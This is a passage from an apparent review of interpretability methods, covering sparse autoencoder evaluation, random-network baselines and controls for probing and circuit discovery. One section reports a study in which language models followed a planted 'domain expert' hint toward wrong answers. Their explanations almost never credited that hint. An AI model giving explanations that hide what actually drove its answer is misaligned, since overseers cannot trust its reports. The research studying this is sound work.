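Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides separately for 2,600 features in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. They took the 20 highest words in each feature's vocabulary projection and computed

input score = share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among the 20 words

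The output score measures the probability and rank that the best of the 20 words reaches when a researcher amplifies the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for the word "hair". Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

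Choosing features by output score made steering more effective. Without selection, a generated text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's 20 words. Requiring an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random did not help. But the output score and this measure of success use the same 20 words, so some agreement between them is built in.

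The results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, are more independent, because a language model judges the text against a stated concept. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, steering with selected SAE features scored 0.55 and 0.47. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right relative to the 0.19 and 0.14 that AxBench originally reported for SAEs. Relative to their own unselected features, which scored 0.29 and 0.39, the gains were about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The rest of the reported improvement must come from other differences between the two sets of experiments. Prompting the model scored much higher, at about 1.07.

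Vocabulary projection is also a questionable measure of output in early layers. *From Input to Output* (2026) notes that the projected words in these layers often resemble the words that activated the feature. The projection can therefore repeat the input evidence, in which case agreement between the two is not agreement between different methods. The paper measures output by changing the feature in texts where it is already active. This seems a better test for the war feature, whose effect may depend on a business context that "I think" does not provide.

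### Four scores for one description

A single interpretability score can hide which part of a description is wrong. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four:

- Clarity compares a feature's activations on texts that a language model wrote from the description with its activations on ordinary texts.
- Responsiveness makes the same comparison for real texts that do or do not contain the concept.
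- Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature strongly are all about the concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature makes the model produce more text about the concept.

For clarity and responsiveness, let P be the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept activates the feature more than one without it. The score is |2P − 1|, so it is 0 if the two kinds of text have the same effect and 1 if they separate completely. Faithfulness compares the share of outputs that contain the concept at the best setting, R_max, with the share when the feature is at zero, R₀:

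faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀)

Negative values count as 0. If 10% of outputs mention the concept with the feature at zero and 28% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 0.2.

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". New sentences about belts did not activate it well, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the real texts that activated it contained the word "belt". This is a discriminant failure that a search through existing text would probably miss.

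Purity is the main discriminant score among the four. Puri and colleagues found that many descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity. Selecting descriptions by simulation score would therefore not have removed the ones that missed a second meaning.

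They also compared several ways of describing SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Descriptions from vocabulary projection had the highest faithfulness (0.29) and the lowest clarity (0.38). Their own descriptions from activating texts scored 0.21 for faithfulness and 0.57 for clarity. This agrees with the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. However, the faithfulness score uses the strongest effect at any setting and does not check whether the generated text still makes sense.

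### Does an interpretable SAE steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on interpretability, by how well a language model could predict activations from descriptions, and on steering, by whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

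Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time. Among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, the correlation was 0.54. With about 520 active features it was −0.22, though 15 SAEs are too few to show that the true value is negative.

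This correlation compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't establish that a feature with a clearer description is better for steering. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, steering improved, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. An interpretability score is therefore a poor guide to which SAE will steer best, at least when features are selected this way.

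A description based on the texts that activate a feature can still correctly describe the feature's inputs. But it is a mistake to assume that it also describes the feature's effect on the model's output, for example when choosing features to steer with.

### RAVEL: changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

The output tests described so far measure whether a concept becomes more common, but not whether anything else changes. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also tests for other changes. In the procedure Korznikov and colleagues describe for SAEs, the SAE turns the model's activations for each of the names "Paris" and "Tokyo" into features. A trained mask selects which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and the decoder turns the result back into activations for the model.

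Suppose an edit targets a city's country. If it succeeds, the model should complete "Paris is in" with "Japan" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". RAVEL calls the first requirement cause and the second isolation, and tests both by intervention. Cause is a convergent test, because editing features that supposedly carry the country should change the country the model gives. Isolation is a demanding discriminant test, because a city's country and language are closely related and an edit could easily change both.

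The final score is the average of cause and isolation, which makes it harder to interpret. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5 (cause 0, isolation 1), and so does an edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect (cause 1, isolation 0). A score of 0.72 could mean 0.90 for cause and 0.54 for isolation, or the reverse. Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, a high result on one could not make up for a low result on the other.

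The mask also selects features because copying them produces the right edit. A good score is therefore evidence that some combination of features in the dictionary separates the attributes, but not that the labels on individual features are correct.

### Autoencoders with random parts

If scores like these certify that an SAE has found the model's own features, an SAE with random features should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines to check this:

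- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction d at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each feature should fire.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder keeps the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature at random values. Only the threshold and the decoder learn.

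They report that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing on RAVEL. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately a probe classifies texts from that feature alone.

These figures come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder gives the ones for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder gives the one for probing. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B show how much this matters:

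| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder does well at probing but scores little more on editing than an edit that does nothing. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across both models, with three training runs for each SAE. Three runs are too few to conclude that trained SAEs and baselines perform equally in the remaining comparisons.

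The probing result is still a serious problem for that measure. Guessing would score 0.5, so an SAE with a frozen, random decoder achieves almost nine tenths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. The gap between the two SAEs is wider with five features, which fits this explanation less well, though the frozen decoder still reaches 0.80.

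The editing scores from the other layers tested add little evidence, because they are all so close to 0.5 that the test could hardly have separated good features from bad ones. In a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52.

The interpretability result should be read differently, because a feature's description is about when the feature fires. The soft-frozen decoder baseline can still learn when its features fire, since its encoder is trained freely, so they may really respond to what their descriptions mention. The frozen encoder baseline has random activation patterns, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Random patterns can therefore produce clear descriptions, as random directions did in BERT, but much less often than learned patterns do.

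### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

One can object that a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room. It allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the part perpendicular to its starting point can then have a length of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

A direction in the random baseline could therefore learn to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, even if the two were unrelated at the start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

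Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 directions can reach a given true feature exactly. However, a partial match is enough for the objection to hold.

They also repeated the experiment with tighter limits. Editing scores were 0.73 with a minimum cosine of 0.8, 0.71 with 0.9 and 0.68 with 0.95, so most of the performance remained even at the tightest limit, where the learned part could be at most about 0.31 long. They regard this as evidence that the measures are insensitive to what an SAE learns. But a decoder frozen at the same kind of random start scored 0.56. The small movement that a cosine of 0.95 permits therefore accounts for most of the difference between a frozen decoder and a trained one, which suggests that the gain comes mostly from the learned part.

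Ordinary training may not move the directions much further at first. After a tenth of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and the cosines between its directions and their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8. A soft-frozen SAE may therefore resemble an ordinary one stopped early in training, which would help explain their similar scores. But the similarity also makes a good score weaker evidence that an ordinary SAE's directions are the model's own features.

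On balance, the soft-frozen decoder is a weak stand-in for a random dictionary, but it is a good test of the stronger claim that a feature's direction is the one the model uses. An SAE whose directions all stay close to arbitrary starting points can be about as easy to describe, and as useful for editing, as one without that limit, so high scores on those measures cannot establish the claim.

### A test with known features

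The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active in each example. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a high cosine similarity with it.

When some features were much more common than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, an architecture with nested dictionaries, recovered only 7 to 9%. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

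The features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. This helps explain how an SAE that captures the common features can miss thousands of rare ones and still reconstruct the activations fairly well.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many features can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK did not keep this advantage on Gemma, where SAEs with frozen parts again performed almost as well as trained ones. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in real text, but TopK also recovered features best on a second synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

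Two SAEs in the experiment had the same explained variance, but one recovered about five times as many of the right features as the other. This is strong evidence that reconstruction is a poor test of whether an SAE has found them. The experiment is weaker evidence about how many features SAEs miss in language models, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions may be harder to separate than 160 in 2,304.

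### Descriptions of a model that has learned nothing

Another control is to train the SAE normally but randomize the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones of similar size, with or without replacing the word embeddings, and also used the models as they were before training. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

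The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was wider in small models. In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, and scores fell to about chance. The scoring procedure can therefore reject descriptions, and the random models must preserve something it detects.

Much of what random networks preserve is probably the identity of the words. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a language model can describe it correctly. The description is true of the feature, but training the network did not produce the pattern. A high fuzzing score therefore doesn't show whether the model learned a feature or whether it was already available in the input.

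Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differed more clearly in how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there respond to broader concepts. In random models, features tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens in every layer. They don't treat the spread as a direct measure of abstractness, and it isn't enough on its own, because the control with random embeddings also had a high spread.

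The failure may be partly specific to language, where individual words are informative and most of them are rare. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. An SAE could not find a useful chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, by recognizing a single move.

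## Whether a model's explanation uses the cue that changed its answer

Training an autoencoder on a random network controls for patterns that exist without any learning. Testing whether a model uses a particular piece of information requires a narrower control, which omits only that piece and keeps the procedure the same. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, built such controls for three types of evidence that had all looked favourable without them.

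When a language model answers a question and then explains its answer, it generates the explanation in a further pass through the network. It might base the explanation on whatever caused the answer, or it might construct a plausible reason from the question and the answer alone.

### A cue that explanations rarely mention

The models answered multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Before each question stood the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. Eftekharizadeh ran 2,116 questions with and without this cue and computed

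cue effect = share of answers X with the cue − share of answers X without it

The subtraction matters because the three main models chose X about 22% of the time anyway. The cue effect was 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3.2-1B, a fourth model added later, it was 29.7 points.

The prompt then continued with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases in three of the models and in 6.4% in Qwen3-8B. An automatic detector counted the mentions, and a search of the 8,464 explanations found only eight it had missed. But each explanation stopped after 48 tokens, so a later mention would not have counted.

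An explanation can use the cue without naming it, so the text cannot settle the question. To look inside the model, Eftekharizadeh wrote a second version of each prompt, in which the expert recommends a different wrong option, X′. The answer to be explained stays X in both versions. An internal edit then gets a score for how far it moves the probabilities of the explanation's first token towards those of the second version:

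Δ = ⟨p* − p, u⟩ ÷ ⟨p′ − p, u⟩

Here p is the original list of probabilities, p* is the list after the edit, p′ is the list when the cue names X′, and u = log p′ − log p. The brackets denote a dot product. An edit with Δ = 1 has as much effect as rewriting the cue to name X′.

Rewriting the cue slightly changes these probabilities, so the explanation is at least somewhat sensitive to the cue. It is still unclear whether the internal states under test carry that influence. Rewriting the cue so that the expert recommends X′ changes the option named, but it also makes the expert disagree with the answer under discussion. Even a clear positive result could therefore reflect the disagreement rather than the option named.

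### Attribution to a few components

In earlier work on Qwen3-1.7B with a differently worded cue, 24 of the model's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. For the cue's effect on the explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones, which looks like evidence of a small circuit that carries the cue.

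The rival explanation is that some components matter for writing any fluent text. Comparing against random components from the same layers controls for this only partly, since those may matter less for writing in general. On a separate set of questions, Eftekharizadeh also required the effect to be at least twice its standard deviation and the top components to recover at least twice as much as the random ones. The ratios were 0.57 and 1.85, so neither requirement was met.

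The top components still did better than random ones, so this failure is mostly due to a lack of statistical power. Another check also suggests low power. When the score covered the whole text instead of one position, the ratio for the answer circuit fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect. If a change in scoring can make a circuit that strong undetectable, the method is unlikely to find a weaker one.

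### Activations carried from one pass to another

Patching activations from the answering pass into the explanation pass provided the second kind of evidence. It gave a Δ of 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of rewriting the cue.

Any foreign activation might disturb the explanation, however, so the control was a donor run with the other cue. If the patch really carried the cue, a donor naming X′ should move the probabilities towards X′ and a donor naming X should not. The donor naming X had produced the 0.194, and the donor naming X′ produced 0.189. One can split the effect into two parts:

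generic part = (0.189 + 0.194) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.192

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.003

Nearly all of the effect was generic and arose because the patch put activations from the cue's tokens onto tokens of the question. Eftekharizadeh corrected the alignment with a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert reaches no conclusion. After this correction, the generic part was −0.005 (95% interval −0.050 to 0.035) and the cue-specific part was −0.001 (−0.020 to 0.011). The paper's main text describes the generic part as clearly nonzero, but this is true only for the misaligned run and for a sham donor whose expert recommended a nonexistent option.

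The corrected experiment rules out a large transfer of the cue, but it used 40 questions and one model, and its interval includes a cue-specific part as large as about 2% of a real cue change. The experiment could not have detected an effect of 0.28%, the largest that the study's third method found in any model.

### A direction that recovers the cue

For the third kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions to the activations at the last token before the answer. A single direction for the cue failed in development, because the cue can name any of up to seven options. The final version gives each option its own effect β, and the direction for a question is

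v = (β_X′ − β_X) ÷ ‖β_X′ − β_X‖

On questions not used in the fitting, the estimated effects accounted for 94% to 97% of the squared difference between the two versions' activations (R² of 0.94 to 0.97). This is less impressive than it sounds because the cue's words are in the prompt and the layer, the second or third, was the one with the highest R² in development.

A direction can be readable without affecting the output, as with phrase boundaries in BERT, so two interventions tested whether v affects it. The first erased the activation's component along v, and the second replaced that component with its value from the prompt that names X′. Both were repeated with two kinds of control direction in place of v.

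The first kind was random but matched the covariance of the activations, so it favoured the directions along which they normally vary. This is a fairer comparison than a plain random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that covariance-matched directions change GPT-2's output more than plain random ones do.

The second kind of direction came from the same fitting procedure with scrambled labels. For one training question, the difference between options B and D might be treated as a difference between F and A, and each question was scrambled differently. This resembles Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, but here the scrambled direction is then used in an intervention. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) had already used scrambled labels to challenge claims that models can report their own internal states.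 In one task, models predicted labels derived from a probe on their activations. When the probe was trained on random labels, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

To pass, a cue direction needed an effect whose interval excluded zero. The control's effect also had to be less than half as large, with the upper end of a 95% interval for the ratio below 0.5. Finally, the control's effect had to be at most 10% of the effect of a real cue change, but effects in this experiment were so small that every control met this condition.

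| | R² | Effect of erasing, % of a real cue change | Effect of replacing, % of a real cue change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | 0.00 (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | −0.001 (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047 (0.020 to 0.075) |

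In Qwen3-1.7B, there was no clear effect for a control to explain. In Qwen3-8B, replacement had a statistically detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of a real cue change.

The strongest case was erasure in Llama-3.2-3B. Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.28%, while erasing the covariance-matched directions had small effects in the opposite direction (−0.03% to −0.10%). The interval for the difference excluded zero in all three random draws of the controls. Given an R² of 0.95 and an effect clearly larger than that of a realistic random direction, many researchers would have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

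The scrambled directions had effects of 0.17% to 0.22%, or 61% to 76% of the cue direction's effect. Any direction produced by this procedure would therefore account for most of the cue's apparent influence. The cue direction still had a larger effect in each draw, by 0.07 to 0.11 percentage points, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the three draws. The result fails the study's rule, but a small part of the effect may depend on the right labels.

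### Checking the size of each edit

Edits can differ in size even when every direction has a length of 1. If an activation is (6, 1), erasing along the first axis changes it by 6 and erasing along the second changes it by 1. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how much each intervention changed the activations.

The audit supports the main comparison in the strongest case, Llama-3.2-3B. Erasures along the scrambled directions were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those along the cue direction, so larger edits don't explain the scrambled directions' effect. In Qwen3-8B, erasures along the control directions were 1.5 to 3.5 times as large, which could exaggerate the controls' effects.

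The audit matters most for Llama-3.2-1B, the only model to pass. Replacement along its cue direction had a small effect, but the scrambled directions produced only 16% to 23% of that effect and the covariance-matched directions 1% to 4%. All six comparisons met the rule. However, edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched directions.

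The scrambled edits were 0.355 to 0.385 times the size of the cue edits. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, edits of equal size would raise the scrambled directions' share from 16–23% to roughly 42–65%. The model would then probably have failed, because the rule requires the upper end of the interval to be below 50%. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the imbalance, and did not change the rule afterwards.

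The imbalance comes largely from the replacement method, because the edit is the part of the difference between the two prompts that lies along the chosen direction, and the cue direction was fitted to that difference. One remedy is to scale the edits. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) adjusts the steering directions until they all change the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

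### Are the controls too strict?

A scrambled direction still contains cue information, although it is meant to contain none about which option the cue named. Scrambling breaks the link between an option and its direction, but the result is a mixture of the same differences between prompts, which consist mostly of cue information. With seven options, the option effects can differ along at most six dimensions, and a scrambled direction will lie mostly within them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the explanation might be sensitive to changes anywhere in those dimensions. The scrambled directions would then have an effect because the model uses cue information, and the control would count this against the claim.

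Luo and colleagues measured a similar problem in steering. They took a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B agree with users less, and built 320 controls by randomly reversing the examples it came from. A quarter of the controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the original direction. The four controls that had a larger effect than the original all had cosines above 0.8. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines with any control of this kind.

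Eftekharizadeh does not report how much the control directions overlap the cue direction, but one can estimate this from the sizes of the replacement edits. The cue direction is nearly parallel to the difference between the two prompts, so the size of a control's edit divided by the size of the cue's edit is roughly the absolute cosine between the control direction and that difference. In Llama-3.2-1B this gives about 0.37 for scrambled directions and 0.08 for covariance-matched ones. If only the overlap mattered, erasing along a direction with an overlap of 0.37 would reproduce about 0.37² ≈ 0.14 of the effect of erasing along the cue direction. If the overlap is similar in Llama-3.2-3B, it would explain a small part of the 61% to 76%. The objection about the wider region would remain, but one could test it with a direction fitted in the same way to an unrelated property of the prompts,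 such as the subject of the question.

Steering directions do pass controls with scrambled labels. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared 109 steering interventions in four models with such controls. On average, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, and the scrambled ones raised it by 0.1. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because steering along v and along −v has opposite effects, so the effects of randomly oriented controls tend to cancel out. Erasing along v and along −v, however, is the same operation. The real direction beat nearly all of its scrambled controls in 72.5% of individual comparisons. In three of the four models, it did so less often than against plain random directions, so scrambling was the harder test there too.

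### "Not established" and "absent"

Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as showing only that an experiment did not establish the claim, not that the explanation makes no use of the cue. This rule is right for insensitive tests. Suppose a test would pass 20% of the time if the model used the cue and 5% of the time if it didn't. A failure is then 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84 times as likely if the model used the cue as if it didn't, so it lowers a 50% belief that the model used the cue only to about 46%.

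In Qwen3-1.7B, the interval for the average effect of erasing the cue direction was narrow, reaching at most about 0.3% of the effect of a real cue change, positive or negative. A larger average contribution from that direction at the edited position is therefore unlikely. But the expert's sentence was still in the prompt, and the edit changed only one position after it, in an early layer. The explanation pass could have taken the cue directly from the sentence, and the experiment would then have shown almost no effect even though the explanation used the cue.

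Training can link a model's explanations to its answers. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a hint were removed, while keeping its answers close to the original model's. They patched activations at many layers and positions, and the patches' effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained on explanations alone. The second model is a useful control because some positions will affect both outputs in any model. Both models had special training, so the result doesn't contradict the failures in ordinary models.

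The study has one author, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. The attribution and transport tests of the explanation used only development data from Qwen3-1.7B, so the evidence that two of the three methods failed comes from one small model. All the main tests used the expert sentence, which was chosen because it changed answers most. A bias learned in training has no such sentence in the prompt and may be harder to locate.

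The prompts also told every model that it had chosen X, even when it had not. Llama-3.2-1B did not follow the cue on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions, and the analysis of its internals pooled these with the questions where it did. Some of the model's explanations therefore justified an answer it had not given.

Fixing the analysis in advance was a strength. On the questions used to settle the design, erasing Llama-3.2-1B's cue direction had 0.18% of the effect of a real cue change, and the interval excluded zero. On the test questions, the estimate was −0.06% and the interval included zero.

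## What the methods have in common and which errors they share

The false clock label passed four tests because exemplar search, ablation and probing all relied on photographs in which clocks and arcs appear together. Real studies also reuse data, directions and judges across tests. The table compares seven claims about network internals by the tests researchers ran on them.

| Trait claimed | Methods | Did they agree? | Discriminant test | Outcome |
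|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 units detect curves | Optimized images, photographs, drawn shapes, weights | Yes | Drawn angles, blind sorting of photographs | Passed at strong activations, unclear at weak ones |
| BERT neuron 221 represents songs | Exemplar search in several corpora | No | Random directions (for BERT neurons in general) | Failed |
| Synthesized images show how a network processes photographs | Synthesized images, photographs | Only in late layers | Photographs of other classes | Failed in most layers |
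| A network needs class-selective units | Selectivity or activation, ablation | Not for overall accuracy, partly for single classes | Removing units selective for another category | Passed for groups of face and scene units |
| A network uses what a probe can read | Probes, removal or editing | Partly in BERT, yes in the Othello model | Random directions in BERT, moves that an edit should leave alone in Othello | Mixed in BERT, passed in Othello |
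| A sparse autoencoder feature represents the concept in its description | Activating texts, effects on output | Often not | Random baselines, edits that should spare related attributes | Mixed, with some random baselines close behind |
| An explanation uses the cue that changed the answer | Attribution, patching, fitted directions | All looked favourable before the controls | The other cue, scrambled labels | Not established, except for one pass with unequal edits |

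The claims about the curve units and the Othello board did well on both agreement and discrimination. For these two, the correct result came from outside the network: a drawing program determined it for the curves, and the rules of the game determined it for Othello. The other claims depended more on a dataset, a language model or a fitted direction to define the trait. Seven hand-picked claims are too few to estimate how often agreement predicts a passed discriminant test, but the cue study gives reason for caution, because three favourable results there did not hold up under their controls.

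### Shared errors, pair by pair

Exemplar search, probing and ablation often share a dataset, as they did for the clock label, and that dataset can also leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared circuits with the full model separately on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. In the IOI task, a circuit reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Adding omitted attention heads raised this to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size helped less. If several methods used only prompts the model answers correctly, they could all favour the incomplete circuit.

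Exemplar search and optimized images both miss the middle of a unit's activation range. Ablation on ordinary inputs avoids this problem because it removes the unit's activation at whatever level it occurs.

Probing and erasure often use the same direction. If a probe for clocks has picked up arcs, erasing its direction will remove arcs too, and the damage will seem to confirm the clock label. Similarly, describing a sparse autoencoder feature and then steering with it both assume that the autoencoder's dictionary is sound. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A description and a steering test could agree about one of those features without showing that it is a basic part of the model's computation.

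When the same language model writes and scores descriptions of features, its biases can affect both steps. The model may be biased toward whatever is easy to put into words, which would help explain why Heap and colleagues found clear descriptions for features of random networks. Using a different language model for each step would help only if the models had different biases.

In nearly every pair of methods, the same hypothesis shapes both. A researcher who already believes that a unit detects curves will draw curves, define the categories for sorting photographs and decide which later units look relevant with that belief in mind. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* argues that relying on this kind of intuition has already led to misleading conclusions about single neurons. Researchers can remove this source of error by choosing a test that favours a rival hypothesis, but not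 by using a new algorithm.

| Pair of methods | What they usually share | A way to make them more independent |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar search and optimized images | The unit, the top of its range, the person reading the images | Measure moderate activations |
| Exemplar search and probing | The dataset and the activations | Train the probe on inputs from another source |
| Probing and erasure | The direction and the labels behind it | Also erase a direction fitted to a related property |
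| Automated description and automated score | The activating texts and the judge | Score the description on near misses that people have checked |
| Two scores for one ablated circuit | Everything except the formula | Change the inputs and the replacement values |
| Hand-built inputs and ablation | The unit and the hypothesis | Choose inputs and outcomes that could favour a rival |

The last pair is the closest to independent, especially if the ablation test uses a separate dataset. Drawn shapes and the weights behind a curve unit are also close to independent.

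Reading a property and changing behaviour through it can give different results. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used 400 cases judged by physicians to compare four interpretability methods for correcting language models that had missed patients who needed urgent care. According to its title, the methods could not correct the errors despite "near-perfect internal representations". Such a disagreement means that agreement between the methods is not automatic, though it doesn't prove that their errors are independent.

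Joshi and colleagues' example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, fits Schupbach's point about ruling out rivals. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up all suggest that they are the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

### Plausible findings in random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions shown, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its examples include probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and tests of whether a network implements a given algorithm, all applied to networks with random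 weights.

These examples show that each method can go wrong, but they don't show that the methods make the same errors, because different researchers examined different networks and looked for different things. To measure shared error, researchers would need to run two methods on the same random networks and count how often both return the same label.

The paper's own experiments suggest one reason why they might. They compare a probe's score on a trained network with its scores on B random ones:

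p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

Probes for positive or negative sentiment, using 1,000 film-review sentences, beat guessing in every layer of trained BERT. But they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions significantly only in the middle layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, a probe can use the identity of the words, which a random network preserves. Exemplar search on a random network would probably find the same words, so it would agree with the probe about something that training had not produced.

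BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random versions grew in later layers, and a larger experiment might detect it. The comparison also depends on what the researcher randomizes. One test on the language model Pythia-160M kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the embeddings alone with an R² of about 0.45. The R² fell to about 0.38 by the end of the random layers, but rose slightly with the trained layers. The trained layers therefore contributed, but most of the geographic information that the probe could read was already in the embeddings of the place names.

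### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a test that rejects random networks may accept more than one account of a trained network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching parts of the network, they found 159 perfect matches.

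In further experiments, they trained networks of different sizes to compute other logic gates. They counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components, so their totals are lower bounds. Networks this small may allow more or fewer explanations than a language model does. Still, if many circuits pass, two methods can agree because they search in the same order or break ties in the same way. Sheng and Fu found that the apparent overlap between two models' circuits depended heavily on how they broke ties.

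*The Dead Salmons* gives a simpler example, in which an input X is 0 or 1 and two components copy it:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

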